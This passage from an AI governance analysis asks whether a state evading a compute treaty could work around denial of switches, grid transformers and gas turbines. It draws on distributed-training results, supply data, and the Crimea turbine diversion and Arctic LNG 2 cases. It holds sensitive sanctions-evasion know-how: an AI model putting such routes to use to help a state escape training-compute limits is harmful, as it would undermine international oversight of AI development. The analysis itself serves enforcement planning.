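The table compares these models with two trained in ordinary clusters. Its computation estimates use six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. MMLU is a set of exam questions with four possible answers each, so guessing scores 25%. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible ending to a short passage.

| Model | Where it trained | Parameters | Tokens | Computation (FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag |
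|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Up to 14 sites | 10 billion | 1.0 trillion | 0.6 × 10²³ | 32.7% | 70.3% |
| Consilience | Over the internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% | 63.7% |
| Covenant-72B | Up to 20 sites | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| LLM360 K2 | One cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5% | 82.9% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | One cluster | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% | 84.3% |

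Covenant-72B is roughly as good as the two models trained on ordinary clusters. Its developers acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled, because the training data and recipes differed. LLaMA-2-70B also dates from 2023, so matching it does not put Covenant-72B near the best models of 2026. Consilience did no better than guessing on MMLU, despite using five times the computation of INTELLECT-1. Limited communication between sites may not be the reason, since poorly chosen data or settings could have the same effect.

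Covenant-72B used about half the computation that the draft treaty would allow. The same 20 sites could have crossed the limit of 10²⁴ operations by training on about twice as much text.

### Doubts about scaling

Most of the controlled tests used far smaller models. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters with eight groups, and the results matched ordinary training. Douillard reports average benchmark scores of 64.1% for the new method and 64.4% for ordinary training. With 16 groups, a 2-billion-parameter model did slightly worse. Cutting each value to 4 bits did no harm, but cutting it to 2 bits raised the model's error by 32%. SparseLoCo also uses 2 bits, but it carries its compression errors forward.

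Adding groups worsens results partly because the groups learn different things. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that the changes from different groups are almost at right angles to one another, so with M groups the average is only about 1/√M as long as each change, or a quarter as long with 16 groups. Averaging the lengths separately from the directions recovered much of the loss. They also found that the method caught up with ordinary training, and slightly passed it, when a small model trained on 50 times as much text. They note, though, that Acker and colleagues (2025) found a variant of DiLoCo worse than ordinary training.

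The scaling laws in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) can be used to estimate how adding sites affects model quality. By Epoch AI's reading of the results, going from one site to eight has the same effect on quality as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. Epoch extrapolates this to 10,000 sites and gets a factor of about 6, since 10,000 is roughly 8^4.4 and 1.5^4.4 is about 6. No one has tested anything close to that many sites. The small-model results in the original DiLoCo study are discouraging, since perplexity was slightly worse with 64 workers (14.96) than with 16 (14.91), even though the 64 used four times as much data and computation.

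Epoch still thinks that training over the internet at the scale of the largest models is technically feasible, and that collecting enough accelerators is the harder part. In December 2025 it put the largest internet runs at 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models. It estimated that the computation in these runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the largest models, and that internet runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. To judge how large the networks used for internet training could get, it looked at Bitcoin and at Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to protein research. It estimated that the training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 and, with longer runs, support 50 to 5,000 times as much computation.

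Epoch expects that growth to last three to six years. At 20 times a year, however, even 5,000-fold growth would take less than three years. Covenant-72B also fell within the range of earlier runs, so growth may already have slowed.

These limits matter less for a haven. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link several of their own data centers from communities that pool computers over the internet. A haven that already owned its accelerators would be more like the companies. It would not have to recruit volunteers, and its sites could be larger and better connected than a community's.

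### What a haven would save on switches and transceivers

Each group in these experiments is an ordinary cluster. Douillard, Rush and colleagues run conventional training within each group, and the sites behind Covenant-72B each used at least one server with fast links between its eight accelerators. A group needs enough memory for the whole model and fast enough links between its accelerators to train it. Even eight B200s held the 72-billion-parameter model only by swapping some of the data structures used for training in and out of memory.

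The savings therefore depend on the size of the groups. The table shows this for the 100,000-accelerator site, whose two-tier network needs about 5,200 main switches. The groups could be in the same building. The last column extends Epoch's rule far beyond the range tested, so the larger figures are rough.

| Arrangement | Copies of the model | Main switches | 800-gigabit transceivers | Computation needed for the same quality |
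|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster | 1 | 5,200 | 800,000 | 1× |
| 25 groups of 4,000 | 25 | 4,800 | 800,000 | 1.9× |
| 196 groups of up to 512 | 196 | 1,600 | 400,000 | 2.8× |
| Each 72-accelerator rack alone | 1,389 | A few dozen ordinary ones | Very few | 4.1× |

Splitting the site into 25 groups saves almost no networking equipment, because each group is still too big for one tier of switches. With groups of up to 512 accelerators, one switch in each of the eight planes can connect a whole group. This eliminates the upper tier, and with it two-thirds of the switches and half of the transceivers. A rack that trains alone needs only its built-in scale-up network and an ordinary connection to the other racks.

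A haven would choose the smaller groups only if it had to. Switches and transceivers are about 5% to 8% of the site's cost, while groups of 512 would, by Epoch's rule, waste nearly two-thirds of its computation. Denying it network equipment would therefore have roughly the same effect as removing 64,000 of its 100,000 accelerators. Even so, a single Vera Rubin rack running at peak speed would reach the draft treaty's limit in 40 days without any scale-out switches.

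The methods are more useful to a haven that can get older switches. With switch chips two generations old, the example site needed three tiers and 31,300 switches. If the haven divided the accelerators into four groups of 25,000, each group would need only two tiers. The site would then need about 18,800 switches, and the number of transceivers (in 800-gigabit equivalents) would fall from 1.2 million to 800,000. The extra cost of using old switch chips would drop from about 10% of the site's price to about 4%. In Google's tests, there was no clear loss of quality with up to eight groups, while Epoch's rule implies that four groups would need 1.3 times the computation. A limit on switch speed would therefore hinder a large haven less than the original switch count suggests.

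Memory limits how small a haven could make the groups. If training takes 16 bytes per parameter, a 671-billion-parameter model needs 10.7 terabytes before counting intermediate results. A Vera Rubin rack has 20.7 terabytes of HBM, so it could hold that model. A model with more than about a trillion parameters would need several racks and switches to connect them.

Some researchers are trying to remove this limit by dividing the model between sites. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a "mixture of experts", a model made partly of specialized sections, only a few of which work on any given token. Each site trains some of the sections. The team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 16 separate accelerators with 48 gigabytes of memory each, and scaled the method up to 9 billion parameters. Another company, Pluralis, places different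 layers of a model at different sites and compresses the results that pass between them by up to 100 times. Its largest such model has 8 billion parameters. Denying network equipment would be much less effective if these methods worked on models a hundred times larger, but no one has shown that they do.

Splitting the work between distant sites would also spread the electrical load. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, notes that a single location can rarely supply 5 gigawatts and that the power is easier to get if the demand is spread over several counties or states. If the example site were split into 25 groups in separate places, each would draw about 18 megawatts, compared with 440 for the single site, but their network would need almost as many switches as the single site's. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites of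 about 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run, and conclude that inspectors may need to monitor fairly small data centers.

### Inference and reinforcement learning

Inference needs even less communication between racks. Accelerators that share a model must exchange data quickly, but they can do so over links within the rack. The traffic between racks and users is mostly text. A rack producing a million tokens a second at 4 bytes each would send 32 megabits per second, about half the upload speed of the home connection in Epoch's example. Operators that run prefill (processing the prompt) on separate accelerators need faster links, but only within a small group of machines.

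Reinforcement learning combines training and inference. Developers use it after the main training, especially to improve reasoning. The model produces many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developers adjust the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference and can run on separate machines, which send back text and need a new copy of the parameters from time to time. They can keep working with a copy that is a few updates old, so a slow link does not stop them. For the 100-billion-parameter model, sending a new copy at 2 bytes per value takes 160 seconds over a 10-gigabit-per-second link.

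The largest published example is INTELLECT-2, in which Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines connected over the internet to further train an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The machines producing attempts used four times as much computation as those adjusting the parameters. At that ratio, a haven with 100,000 accelerators would need a fast scale-out network for only 20,000 of them. Its main network would shrink from about 5,200 switches to about 950, without splitting the training itself into separate groups. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, at a single site, so no one has yet shown this arrangement at the scale of a large data center.

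The haven would still need a model to start from. It could train one with the methods above or download a published one, as Prime Intellect did. Controls on switches and transceivers would do little to prevent the download.

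## Grid transformers

Splitting a training run between groups of accelerators can reduce the number of switches needed, but it doesn't reduce the power the accelerators draw. At 440 megawatts, the 100,000-accelerator site needs five 100 MVA transformers, two spares, and about 200 smaller transformers beside the data halls. Buyers in Europe and North America often wait more than two years for a large transformer. But many countries have factories that make them, and some Chinese factories deliver within a year, so a coalition without China could not deny them to a haven.

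### How transformers work and why large ones take so long

Alternating current in one of a transformer's copper coils magnetizes the steel core in one direction and then the other, 50 or 60 times a second. The changing magnetism produces a voltage in the other coil in proportion to its number of turns. If the first coil has 1,000 turns and the second has 100, 138,000 volts becomes 13,800.

The National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC), a group of executives who advise the US president, separates the two main kinds of transformer by voltage in its draft report *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024). Distribution transformers, such as the 3 MVA units beside the data halls, work at 34,500 volts or less, and large power transformers work above that. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid* (2014) counts only units of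 at least 100 MVA as large. It lists a 75 MVA model that weighs 110 tons and a 750 MVA model that weighs 410 tons.

Manufacturers build large transformers to order because each one has to suit the voltages on both sides, the expected load and the space at the substation. An industry source told the department that factories build only about 1.3 units from each design. Distribution transformers also vary widely, which makes automation harder. NIAC cites an estimate of more than 80,000 designs. But a data center could order 200 identical units, which a factory could build as one batch.

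After the design work, skilled workers stack thin sheets of steel to form the core and wind insulated copper around it. They dry the assembly in an oven because moisture weakens the insulation, then seal it in a tank of oil. Even a little dust can impair the finished unit. A test laboratory then checks its voltages and power rating. Before ordering from a new supplier, utilities usually inspect its factory and quality records, which can take years. A haven that needed transformers quickly could skip much of this checking and accept a higher risk of failure.

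Transformer makers cannot expand quickly. A Hitachi Energy executive quoted in pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026) says the specialized machinery takes two to four years to arrive and new engineers need long training. NIAC says US factories also struggle to find workers. Some makers are wary of expanding because they did so during the housing boom of 2004 to 2007, just before the financial crisis.

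### Waiting times and prices

The table compares averages from two research firms, Wood Mackenzie and Rystad Energy, with other estimates. Wood Mackenzie's figures come from *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* and a later survey in Power Magazine. Rystad's come from its *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (2026), with more detail in Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing*. The head of Hitachi Energy, the largest transformer maker, gave the January 2026 figure in S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026).

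| Date | Wait for a large transformer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 5–12 months from US factories, 6–16 from foreign ones | U.S. Department of Energy |
| 2021 | About 12 months | Wood Mackenzie |
| 2024 | About 28 months | Wood Mackenzie |
| Second quarter of 2025 | About 29 months, or 33 for units that connect power stations to the grid | Power Magazine |
| January 2026 | Up to 40 months | S&P Global |
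| May 2026 | More than 24 months in Europe and North America for 100 MVA and above, and 3–6 years in some cases | Power Peak Digest |

The wait for grid transformers had roughly stopped growing by 2026. Rystad expects it to start shortening within a year as new factories open. Hitachi Energy, a transformer maker with a full order book, expects demand to keep rising, but it has reason to encourage early orders.

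Distribution transformers are easier to get than power transformers. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* put the average wait for padmount units, which stand on a concrete slab, at about 75 weeks. Supply had improved by 2025, when the firm estimated that the United States would have 10% fewer distribution transformers than it needed that year and 30% fewer power transformers.

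Prices have followed a similar path. *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025), based on an industry survey by the International Energy Agency (IEA), found that power transformers cost about 75% more than in 2019. Wood Mackenzie puts the increase at 77%. Rystad found that prices rose only 1% to 3% in 2025. Recent European contracts for units of 50 to 100 MVA cost $30,000 to $35,000 per MVA. At those prices, seven 100 MVA units would cost $21 million to $25 million, or $3 million to $3.5 million each, slightly less than the $4 million each assumed earlier. The Department of Energy's 2011 price for a 75 MVA unit was about $13,300 per MVA, before delivery and installation.

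Higher costs for materials explain only part of the increase. Wood Mackenzie found that makers' profit margins on power transformers had risen about fourfold.

### Who makes them

More than 260 companies run about 400 plants that make power transformers, with a combined capacity of 4.7 million megavolt-amperes (MVA) in 2025, according to Power Peak Digest. An average plant could make the site's 700 MVA in about three weeks, though many plants cannot build units as large as 100 MVA.

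Hitachi Energy, a Swiss company with a Japanese owner, competes with companies including Siemens Energy in Germany, HD Hyundai Electric in South Korea and CG Power in India. Several makers have plants in the United States, but Wood Mackenzie estimated that imports would provide 80% of the country's power transformers and half of its distribution transformers in 2025. Europe is also becoming a net importer.

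China is the largest exporter of transformers. According to the IEA, it accounted for a quarter of world trade in transformers above 10 MVA in 2023, and China, South Korea, Türkiye and Italy together accounted for half. *China Logs Record Transformer Exports Driven by AI Computing Boom* (Pan, 2026) quotes a Chinese industry official who says the country makes about 60% of all transformers. That could be consistent with the IEA's lower figure, because China installs many of its transformers at home. China's exports of transformers of all types rose 36% in 2025 to 64.6 billion yuan, or about $9 billion.

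Chinese makers can also be faster. JSHP Transformer has reportedly delivered medium-sized distribution units to the United States in six months and very large transmission units in a year. But many Chinese factories have full order books, with some data center orders running through 2027, according to People's Daily's *Why Chinese transformers are in high demand globally* (2026).

### Core steel

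Transformer cores need grain-oriented electrical steel, whose crystals line up so that it magnetizes easily in one direction and wastes little energy as heat. According to the IEA, the steel makes up more than 20% of the cost of a large transformer, and its price doubled between 2021 and mid-2023. A coalition that controlled this steel could put pressure on transformer makers in other countries, much as it could use signal processors to influence Chinese transceiver makers.

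China is also the largest producer of this steel, though its share is uncertain. The IEA puts it at about a third, while an analyst quoted in Fastmarkets' *China electrical steel poised for green boost, but experts warn against overcapacity* says it was 56% in 2023, on output of 620,000 tonnes. That tonnage looks too low, because Mysteel's *China's electrical steel output tops 16 million t in '24* (2025) reports total electrical steel output of 16.1 million tonnes in 2024 and capacity of 14.6 million tonnes for motor steel, the other main type. Unless the motor-steel plants exceeded their capacity, China must have made at least 1.5 million tonnes of core steel. China has also gone from net importer to net exporter, according to SMM's *Demand Surge! Boosting China's 2025 Annual Export Volume of Electrical Steel*. Chinese transformer makers therefore do not depend on a coalition for their steel.

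Western producers of grain-oriented electrical steel are struggling. Cleveland-Cliffs is the only US maker, and Germany's Thyssenkrupp closed its French plant from June to September 2026, according to Magnetics Magazine's *Price War in Grain-Oriented Electrical Steel Ripples Through Producers*. In September the European Union set quotas and minimum prices to protect its remaining producers. In 2025, China supplied more than half of EU imports of the steel and products made from it, according to Blenkinsop and Steitz's *EU to impose provisional safeguards to protect electrical steel from imports* (2026).

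The EU measure limits what Europe buys, so it would not stop China from selling steel or transformers to a haven. According to SteelOrbis' *EU imposes provisional safeguard measures on GOES imports* (2026), the quota for Chinese steel is 30,694 tonnes over 155 days. If each of the haven's seven 100 MVA units contained 50 tonnes of core steel, they would need 350 tonnes in total, or about 1% of the quota.

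### Switchgear

A site also needs switchgear, the breakers and switches that connect circuits and disconnect them when something fails. A short circuit can destroy a transformer if the breaker doesn't open in a fraction of a second. Rystad found that switchgear prices rose 45% to 50% between 2020 and 2026 and that standard medium-voltage equipment takes 24 to 32 weeks to arrive. High-voltage breakers take two to three years in Europe and North America, about as long as power transformers.

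A coalition is in much the same position with switchgear as with transformers. India now exports breakers to Europe, and suppliers outside Europe provide about 22% of Europe's breaker imports. Switchgear is also easier than transformers to move unnoticed, since a medium-voltage cabinet fits in an ordinary truck.

### Transformers as a lever

If only Western makers refused to supply the haven, its project could speed up. Suppose a European factory quoted 30 months and a Chinese one 12. Turned away by the European factory, the haven would order from China and get its transformers 18 months sooner. The IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026) puts data center construction at one to three years, so a 12-month delivery could fit within the building schedule.

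A coalition would also have little influence over Chinese transformer makers. The United States was the largest market for Chinese power equipment in 2025 but took only 6.3% of those exports, according to Caixin Global's *China's power equipment exports jump 26%* (2026). The leading Chinese transceiver makers depend far more on American buyers. Beijing could hurt the United States by withholding transformers in retaliation. The president has determined that transformers, high-voltage breakers and core steel are essential to national defense (Federal Register, 2026).

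Even with China as a member, the coalition would also need Türkiye, India, South Korea and Brazil. A haven could also use smaller transformers, which more factories can build. Twelve 40 MVA units would carry the site's 463 MVA load, with no spares. Rystad puts the wait for units above 20 MVA at more than 12 months, about half the wait for units above 100 MVA.

If every maker refused to sell to a haven, it could take transformers from its own substations. A unit from the same grid is more likely to have the right voltages than one from abroad. Utilities told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) that moving a large transformer costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is trivial for a $12.5 billion site. If finding, moving and installing the units took six months, the denial period could not exceed six months, even if the refusal lasted longer.

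Cutting off maintenance would take even longer to have an effect. The Department of Energy found that large transformers in the United States were 38 to 40 years old on average.

The size of large transformers helps a coalition track where they go. North America has only about 30 Schnabel cars, the rail cars that carry the heaviest transformers. Trade statistics already record units above 10 MVA separately. An order for seven 100 MVA units from a country with no new factory or city district to supply would be a reason to look for a data center. A coalition would learn more by asking makers to report such orders than by asking them to refuse.

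None of this would affect a small haven much, because Supermicro's 5-megawatt unit needs only two 3 MVA transformers, about the same transformer capacity as a medium-sized factory.

### Harm to civilians

A transformer shortage affects homes and hospitals first, because the haven's government decides who gets the available transformers. If each home uses 2 kilowatts in the evening, one 100 MVA transformer can serve about 47,000 homes. Diverting five to the data center could leave nearly 240,000 homes without power, unless the substations had spare capacity. Hospitals usually have generators, but these need fuel, and water pumps may have no backup.

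The shortage has already caused delays in rich countries. NIAC reports that utilities in Texas and Oregon warned developers that a lack of equipment could hold up new construction, and it expects longer power cuts after storms if the shortage continues. A country that no supplier would sell to would face the same problem indefinitely.

Iraq in the late 1990s is the closest precedent. The UN committee that reviewed its imports delayed many contracts for electrical equipment, partly because some members feared military use. Power cuts disrupted water treatment and hospitals, but it is hard to say how much the delays contributed, because bombing in 1991 had already destroyed much of the grid.

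A coalition could reduce the harm by withholding only equipment for new, large connections and continuing to supply replacements. The haven might then order a "replacement" for a working transformer and move the old one to the data center. To prevent this, the seller could require the return of the failed unit, but it would also need inspectors to check where the new one went. If the haven refused inspections, the coalition would have to either supply equipment that might power the data center or withhold it from everyone there.

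### Refusing a grid connection

A neighboring state could instead refuse to sell the haven more electricity. Many companies can sell a transformer, but usually only a few neighbors can supply power across a border. The haven can't store months of electricity or smuggle it in, and the neighbor can stop the supply even after the site is running.

This works only if the haven depends on imported power. Suppose it can generate 3,000 megawatts and its demand peaks at 2,900. Adding the 440-megawatt site raises the peak to 3,340, so the haven would need to import 340 megawatts. If the neighbor refuses to supply them, the haven could cut the site's power by 340 megawatts during the busiest four hours of the day, and the site would lose only about 13% of its daily computing. A haven with 500 megawatts to spare could power the site without imports.

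If a neighboring country refuses to supply more electricity, existing customers keep what they have, so this harms civilians less than withholding transformers from the whole country. Cutting off current supply would be much harsher, because the neighbor can't limit the cut to the data center.

In February 2025 Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the grid they shared with Russia and joined the continental European one. This also separated Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland, from the rest of Russia's grid, but Russia had already built new power plants there. A haven without enough generating capacity could prepare in the same way by building its own plants, most likely with gas turbines.

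## Gas turbines and on-site power

Far fewer companies can build a large gas turbine than a large transformer. GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan lead the market, and all three have sold most of their output for years ahead. The three countries' governments, acting together, could deny a haven the best turbines. Western governments and companies tried to keep turbines from two Russian projects, but both started up anyway.

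### Why data centers generate their own power

A utility may need years to build the lines and substations for a large new customer. A developer with its own power plant can start sooner and connect to the grid later or not at all. Siemens Energy's head of investor relations said in June 2026 that buyers were paying extra for fast delivery because speed was "currently more critical than efficiency", according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026).

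Data centers still account for a minority of turbine orders at two of the three big makers. They make up about 20% of the capacity GE Vernova has under contract. *Off-grid costs will push data centers back to utilities* (Penrod, 2026) reports that utilities and independent power producers placed 94% of Mitsubishi's orders in 2024 and 2025, though some of those turbines will also power data centers. Siemens Energy's managers have described its orders differently from one another. A regional sales executive told a US conference in April that data center developers placed most of the new orders (Womack, 2026, *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog*). In August the chief executive called conventional power the main source of growth. The sales executive may have been describing US orders, while the chief executive was describing orders worldwide.

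Mitsubishi's chief executive expects the cost of off-grid power to push data centers back to utilities. Cost would matter less to a haven, because twelve 50-megawatt turbines would add only about 5% to the price of the 100,000-accelerator site. At the 36.9% efficiency of a mid-sized turbine, a 440-megawatt load would also need about a billion cubic meters of gas a year. A haven without its own gas would have to import it, and a neighbor that controlled the pipeline could cut off the supply.

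### Three kinds of engine

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and sends the hot exhaust through rows of blades, which turn a shaft. Heavy-duty turbines are designed for power stations. The 80 large turbines in Mitsubishi's order book average about 440 megawatts each, so one could run the whole example site in cool weather. A combined-cycle plant also uses the exhaust to boil water for a steam turbine. This raises the output of Ansaldo Energia's 78-megawatt AE64.3A to about 120 megawatts from the same gas, but the plant takes longer to build.

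Aeroderivative turbines, which are adapted from jet engines, are smaller, lighter and faster to install than heavy-duty turbines. GE Vernova says it can commission one in about six months, while a heavy-duty turbine may need 18 months of site work after it ships, according to Power Magazine's *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (2026). Some customers therefore start with aeroderivatives and add heavy-duty machines later.

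Piston engines burn gas in cylinders. Each produces up to about 20 megawatts, so a large site needs dozens, and losing one has little effect. Many companies make them.

### The parts that are hard to make

The first row of blades in a large turbine spins in gas hotter than the melting point of the blades' metal. Makers cast these blades from nickel alloys, often as a single crystal, because hot metal tends to fail along the boundaries between crystals. A ceramic core in the mold leaves narrow channels for cooling air, and a ceramic coating protects the outside. The rotor also needs very large forgings that few steelworks can make.

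The supply of castings and forgings limits how fast turbine makers can grow. GE Vernova expects parts arriving in 2027 to support its higher output in 2028. Siemens Energy's chief executive said in August that the company had made substantial progress on a shortage that had been a major concern six to nine months earlier. Two American companies, Howmet and Precision Castparts, cast many of the world's turbine blades, so the US government might be able to pressure foreign turbine makers that buy from them.

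### The order books

The table shows capacity under contract in 2026. A slot reservation holds a place in the production schedule before the customer places a firm order. Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026) gives GE Vernova's figures for June, and Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats* (2026) gives the September total. Siemens Energy's output comes from Utility Dive's *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (2026).

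| Maker | Under contract | Planned output | Delivery of new orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 116 GW in June (53 firm, 63 reserved), 122 GW in September | 20 GW a year now, 24 in 2028, 30 in 2030 | 2031 |
| Siemens Energy | 95 GW in June (69 firm, 26 reserved) | 15–16 GW in fiscal 2026, rising to 2028 | Three years or more |
| Mitsubishi | 35 GW of large turbines in June | At least 30% more by fiscal 2028, then possibly double the 2024 level | 2030 or 2031 |

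GE Vernova's total has nearly doubled to 122 gigawatts, from the 62 gigawatts that GE Vernova (2025) reported a year earlier. At the current rate of 20 gigawatts a year, the company would need about six years to ship that much. If output grows as planned, it will ship about 106 gigawatts between October 2026 and the end of 2030, and the remaining 16 will take up about half of 2031's production. This is consistent with what the chief executive said about 2031. *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company was "more than halfway" to selling that year's production.

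Siemens Energy's firm orders equal about four and a half years of output at the 2026 rate, or six years if reservations are included. Buyers may wait less than that because the company is expanding, and it can build mid-sized machines sooner than large ones. Demand had not slowed by November, when Penrod (2026) reported in *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035* that the company's backlog, which includes grid equipment, had reached €164 billion.

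Mitsubishi's delivery dates vary by source. The 2030 or 2031 in the table comes from its August results. A month earlier, its head of power sales for Europe, the Middle East and Africa said it was signing contracts for delivery between 2031 and 2034, according to S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026).

Estimates of the world's demand and capacity also differ. Mitsubishi counted 96 gigawatts of orders in 2025 and expects an average of about 70 a year over the next five years. Siemens Energy expects 110 to 120, counting turbines above 10 megawatts. Production is lower than recent orders, so backlogs keep growing. S&P Global estimates that the makers' plans could raise production capacity by roughly 30% by 2030. GE Vernova plans a 50% increase and Mitsubishi may double its output, so S&P probably assumes that other makers will expand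 less or that some plans will slip.

Firm orders and reservations at the three companies, plus one order at Ansaldo, total 246.6 gigawatts. The haven's 600 megawatts would be about 0.24% of that. With queues this long, a refusal to sell would mainly stop the haven from paying for an earlier place. A coalition would also have to stop other customers from selling the haven their reservations.

The wait can be much shorter at smaller companies. The Italian maker Ansaldo announced in July 2026 that it would supply eight AE64.3A turbines to a Texas data center project, with the first deliveries in 2027. Together they are rated at 624 megawatts, slightly more than the example site needs. But Kawasaki's orders for small and mid-sized turbines extend about five years, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed by the Chinese site 凤凰网科技.

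### The Siemens turbines in Crimea

The European Union restricted the supply of energy equipment to Crimea after Russia annexed the peninsula in 2014. Crimea had depended on electricity from Ukraine, and Russia planned two gas-fired plants there with a total capacity of about 940 megawatts. In 2015 a Russian state-owned company, Technopromexport, ordered four turbines from a Siemens joint venture in St. Petersburg. Under the contract, the turbines were for a plant at Taman, on the Russian mainland near Crimea.

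In July 2017 Siemens confirmed that all four turbines were in Crimea. It offered to buy them back and sued in Moscow for their return, but the Russian courts rejected its claims. In August the EU sanctioned three people and three companies. The first units started in October 2018, and both plants were at full capacity by March 2019, more than a year later than first planned.

A turbine of this type weighs almost 200 tons, but the buyers didn't have to hide it from customs because the sale to Russia was legal. Afterwards, they only had to move it across a narrow strait. Siemens had relied on a contract clause, which was of little use against a state that controlled both the buyer and the courts. To prevent this, a coalition would need to refuse to sell turbines to any government likely to move them, or keep inspectors at the declared site until the turbines were running.

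The sanctions caused only part of the delay, since building two power plants under time pressure is difficult anyway. Russia got the turbines running without Siemens's official help, but it had decades of experience with similar machines, including one that the Russian company Power Machines had built under a Siemens license. A haven without that experience would probably have had more trouble.

### The turbines for Arctic LNG 2

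Arctic LNG 2 is a plant in northern Russia that chills natural gas into liquid for export. Its owner, Novatek, planned three production lines and ordered about twenty LM9000 turbines from the American company Baker Hughes, some to drive compressors and others to generate electricity. The LM9000 is an aeroderivative turbine of around 70 megawatts, based on a Boeing 777 engine. Only some of the turbines had arrived when the EU banned exports of gas liquefaction equipment to Russia in April 2022 and Western contractors began to leave.

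Novatek used the turbines it already had and reportedly turned to Harbin Guanghan, a Chinese company, for machines of about 30 megawatts to generate the missing power. The first line produced liquefied gas in December 2023, the year originally planned. The second reached the site in the summer of 2024, but the third has fallen years behind. Sanctions did more damage to sales. The United States sanctioned the project itself in November 2023, and no foreign port publicly accepted a cargo until August 2025, when one arrived in southern China.

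This case is weak evidence of how a project would fare with no Western turbines, because Novatek had received some before the ban. It does show that a buyer can replace a large Western turbine with several smaller Chinese ones if it has space and is willing to redesign the plant. The example site would need 17 turbines of 30 megawatts each to carry its load in hot weather, or 19 with two spares. A haven that used its AI models itself would face no direct equivalent of the later US sanctions, because it would have no cargoes for buyers to refuse.

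### What a haven could use instead

China also makes larger turbines. Dongfang Electric's 50-megawatt heavy-duty G50 began commercial operation in 2023 after more than a decade of development, and a Chinese turbine in the 300-megawatt class was first fired in 2024. Exports are at an early stage, and Kazakhstan is reported to be the G50's first foreign buyer. Twelve G50s would match the turbines assumed for the example site. The main doubts are how many Dongfang can make and how reliably they run over many years. Mitsubishi's sales head also ranks China third in turbine demand, after the United States and the Middle East, so Chinese buyers might compete with the haven for turbines.

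Iran is another possible supplier. Despite decades of sanctions, the Iranian company MAPNA builds heavy-duty turbines derived from the same Siemens design as the ones in Crimea.

Piston engines are probably the easiest substitute. The site would need 44 engines of 10 megawatts each, plus about five spares. Finnish, Austrian, American and Chinese companies make suitable engines, and ships use similar ones. Thunder Said Energy, an energy consultancy, expects high prices for gas plants to push buyers toward piston engines. A small haven could run Supermicro's 5-megawatt unit on two or three of the kind of backup generators that hospitals and factories keep.

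A haven could rent a power plant. Karpowership, a Turkish company, moors generator ships at foreign ports and connects them to the local grid. One of its ships in Ghana can produce about 470 megawatts, more than the example site uses. The owner could remove the ship, so a coalition that included Türkiye could put pressure on the haven long after the plant was running.

Fuel cells make electricity from gas without burning it. GE Vernova's chief executive told investors that fuel cells and mobile gas generators cost more per megawatt and use more expensive fuel, Utility Dive reports. His company sells competing gas turbines, but even if he is right, the higher cost would not rule out fuel cells for a haven that spends most of its money on accelerators. A bigger obstacle is that the leading fuel cell makers are American.

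A site powered by solar panels and batteries needs neither turbines nor imported fuel. To supply 440 megawatts day and night, a site in a sunny desert would need about 1,900 megawatts of panels, assuming each megawatt produces 6 megawatt-hours a day. It would also need about 7,000 megawatt-hours of batteries to cover 16 hours. At $700,000 per megawatt of panels and $150 per kilowatt-hour of storage, this would cost about $2.4 billion, or a fifth of the price of the site. The operator would have to cut back computing after several cloudy days. China makes most of the world's solar panels and batteries, so a coalition without China could do little to keep a site from using them.

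Used turbines would be harder to trace than new ones, because many owners sell them and the maker may not be involved in the sale. They can also be bought without a long wait. But the haven would have to find turbines that match its grid frequency, and old ones may already need new blades.

Many energy-rich states would not need these substitutes, because they could supply the site from their existing power stations. In a country with 20 gigawatts of capacity, 440 megawatts is about 2%. Mitsubishi's sales head says Saudi Arabia has ordered more gas turbines than any country except the United States. A government buying on that scale could divert one or two new turbines to a data center and delay an ordinary power station. A coalition could not easily prevent this without refusing turbines to the whole country, which would harm civilians much as withholding transformers would.

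### Maintenance

Makers keep control over turbines for longer than over transformers, because turbines wear out much faster. Heat slowly stretches and cracks the blades, and their protective coating flakes off. If a blade breaks, the fragments can destroy the rows behind it. Operators therefore stop each machine at set intervals to look inside and replace worn parts. GE Vernova's chief executive says its largest turbines have a major outage every four years when they run continuously.

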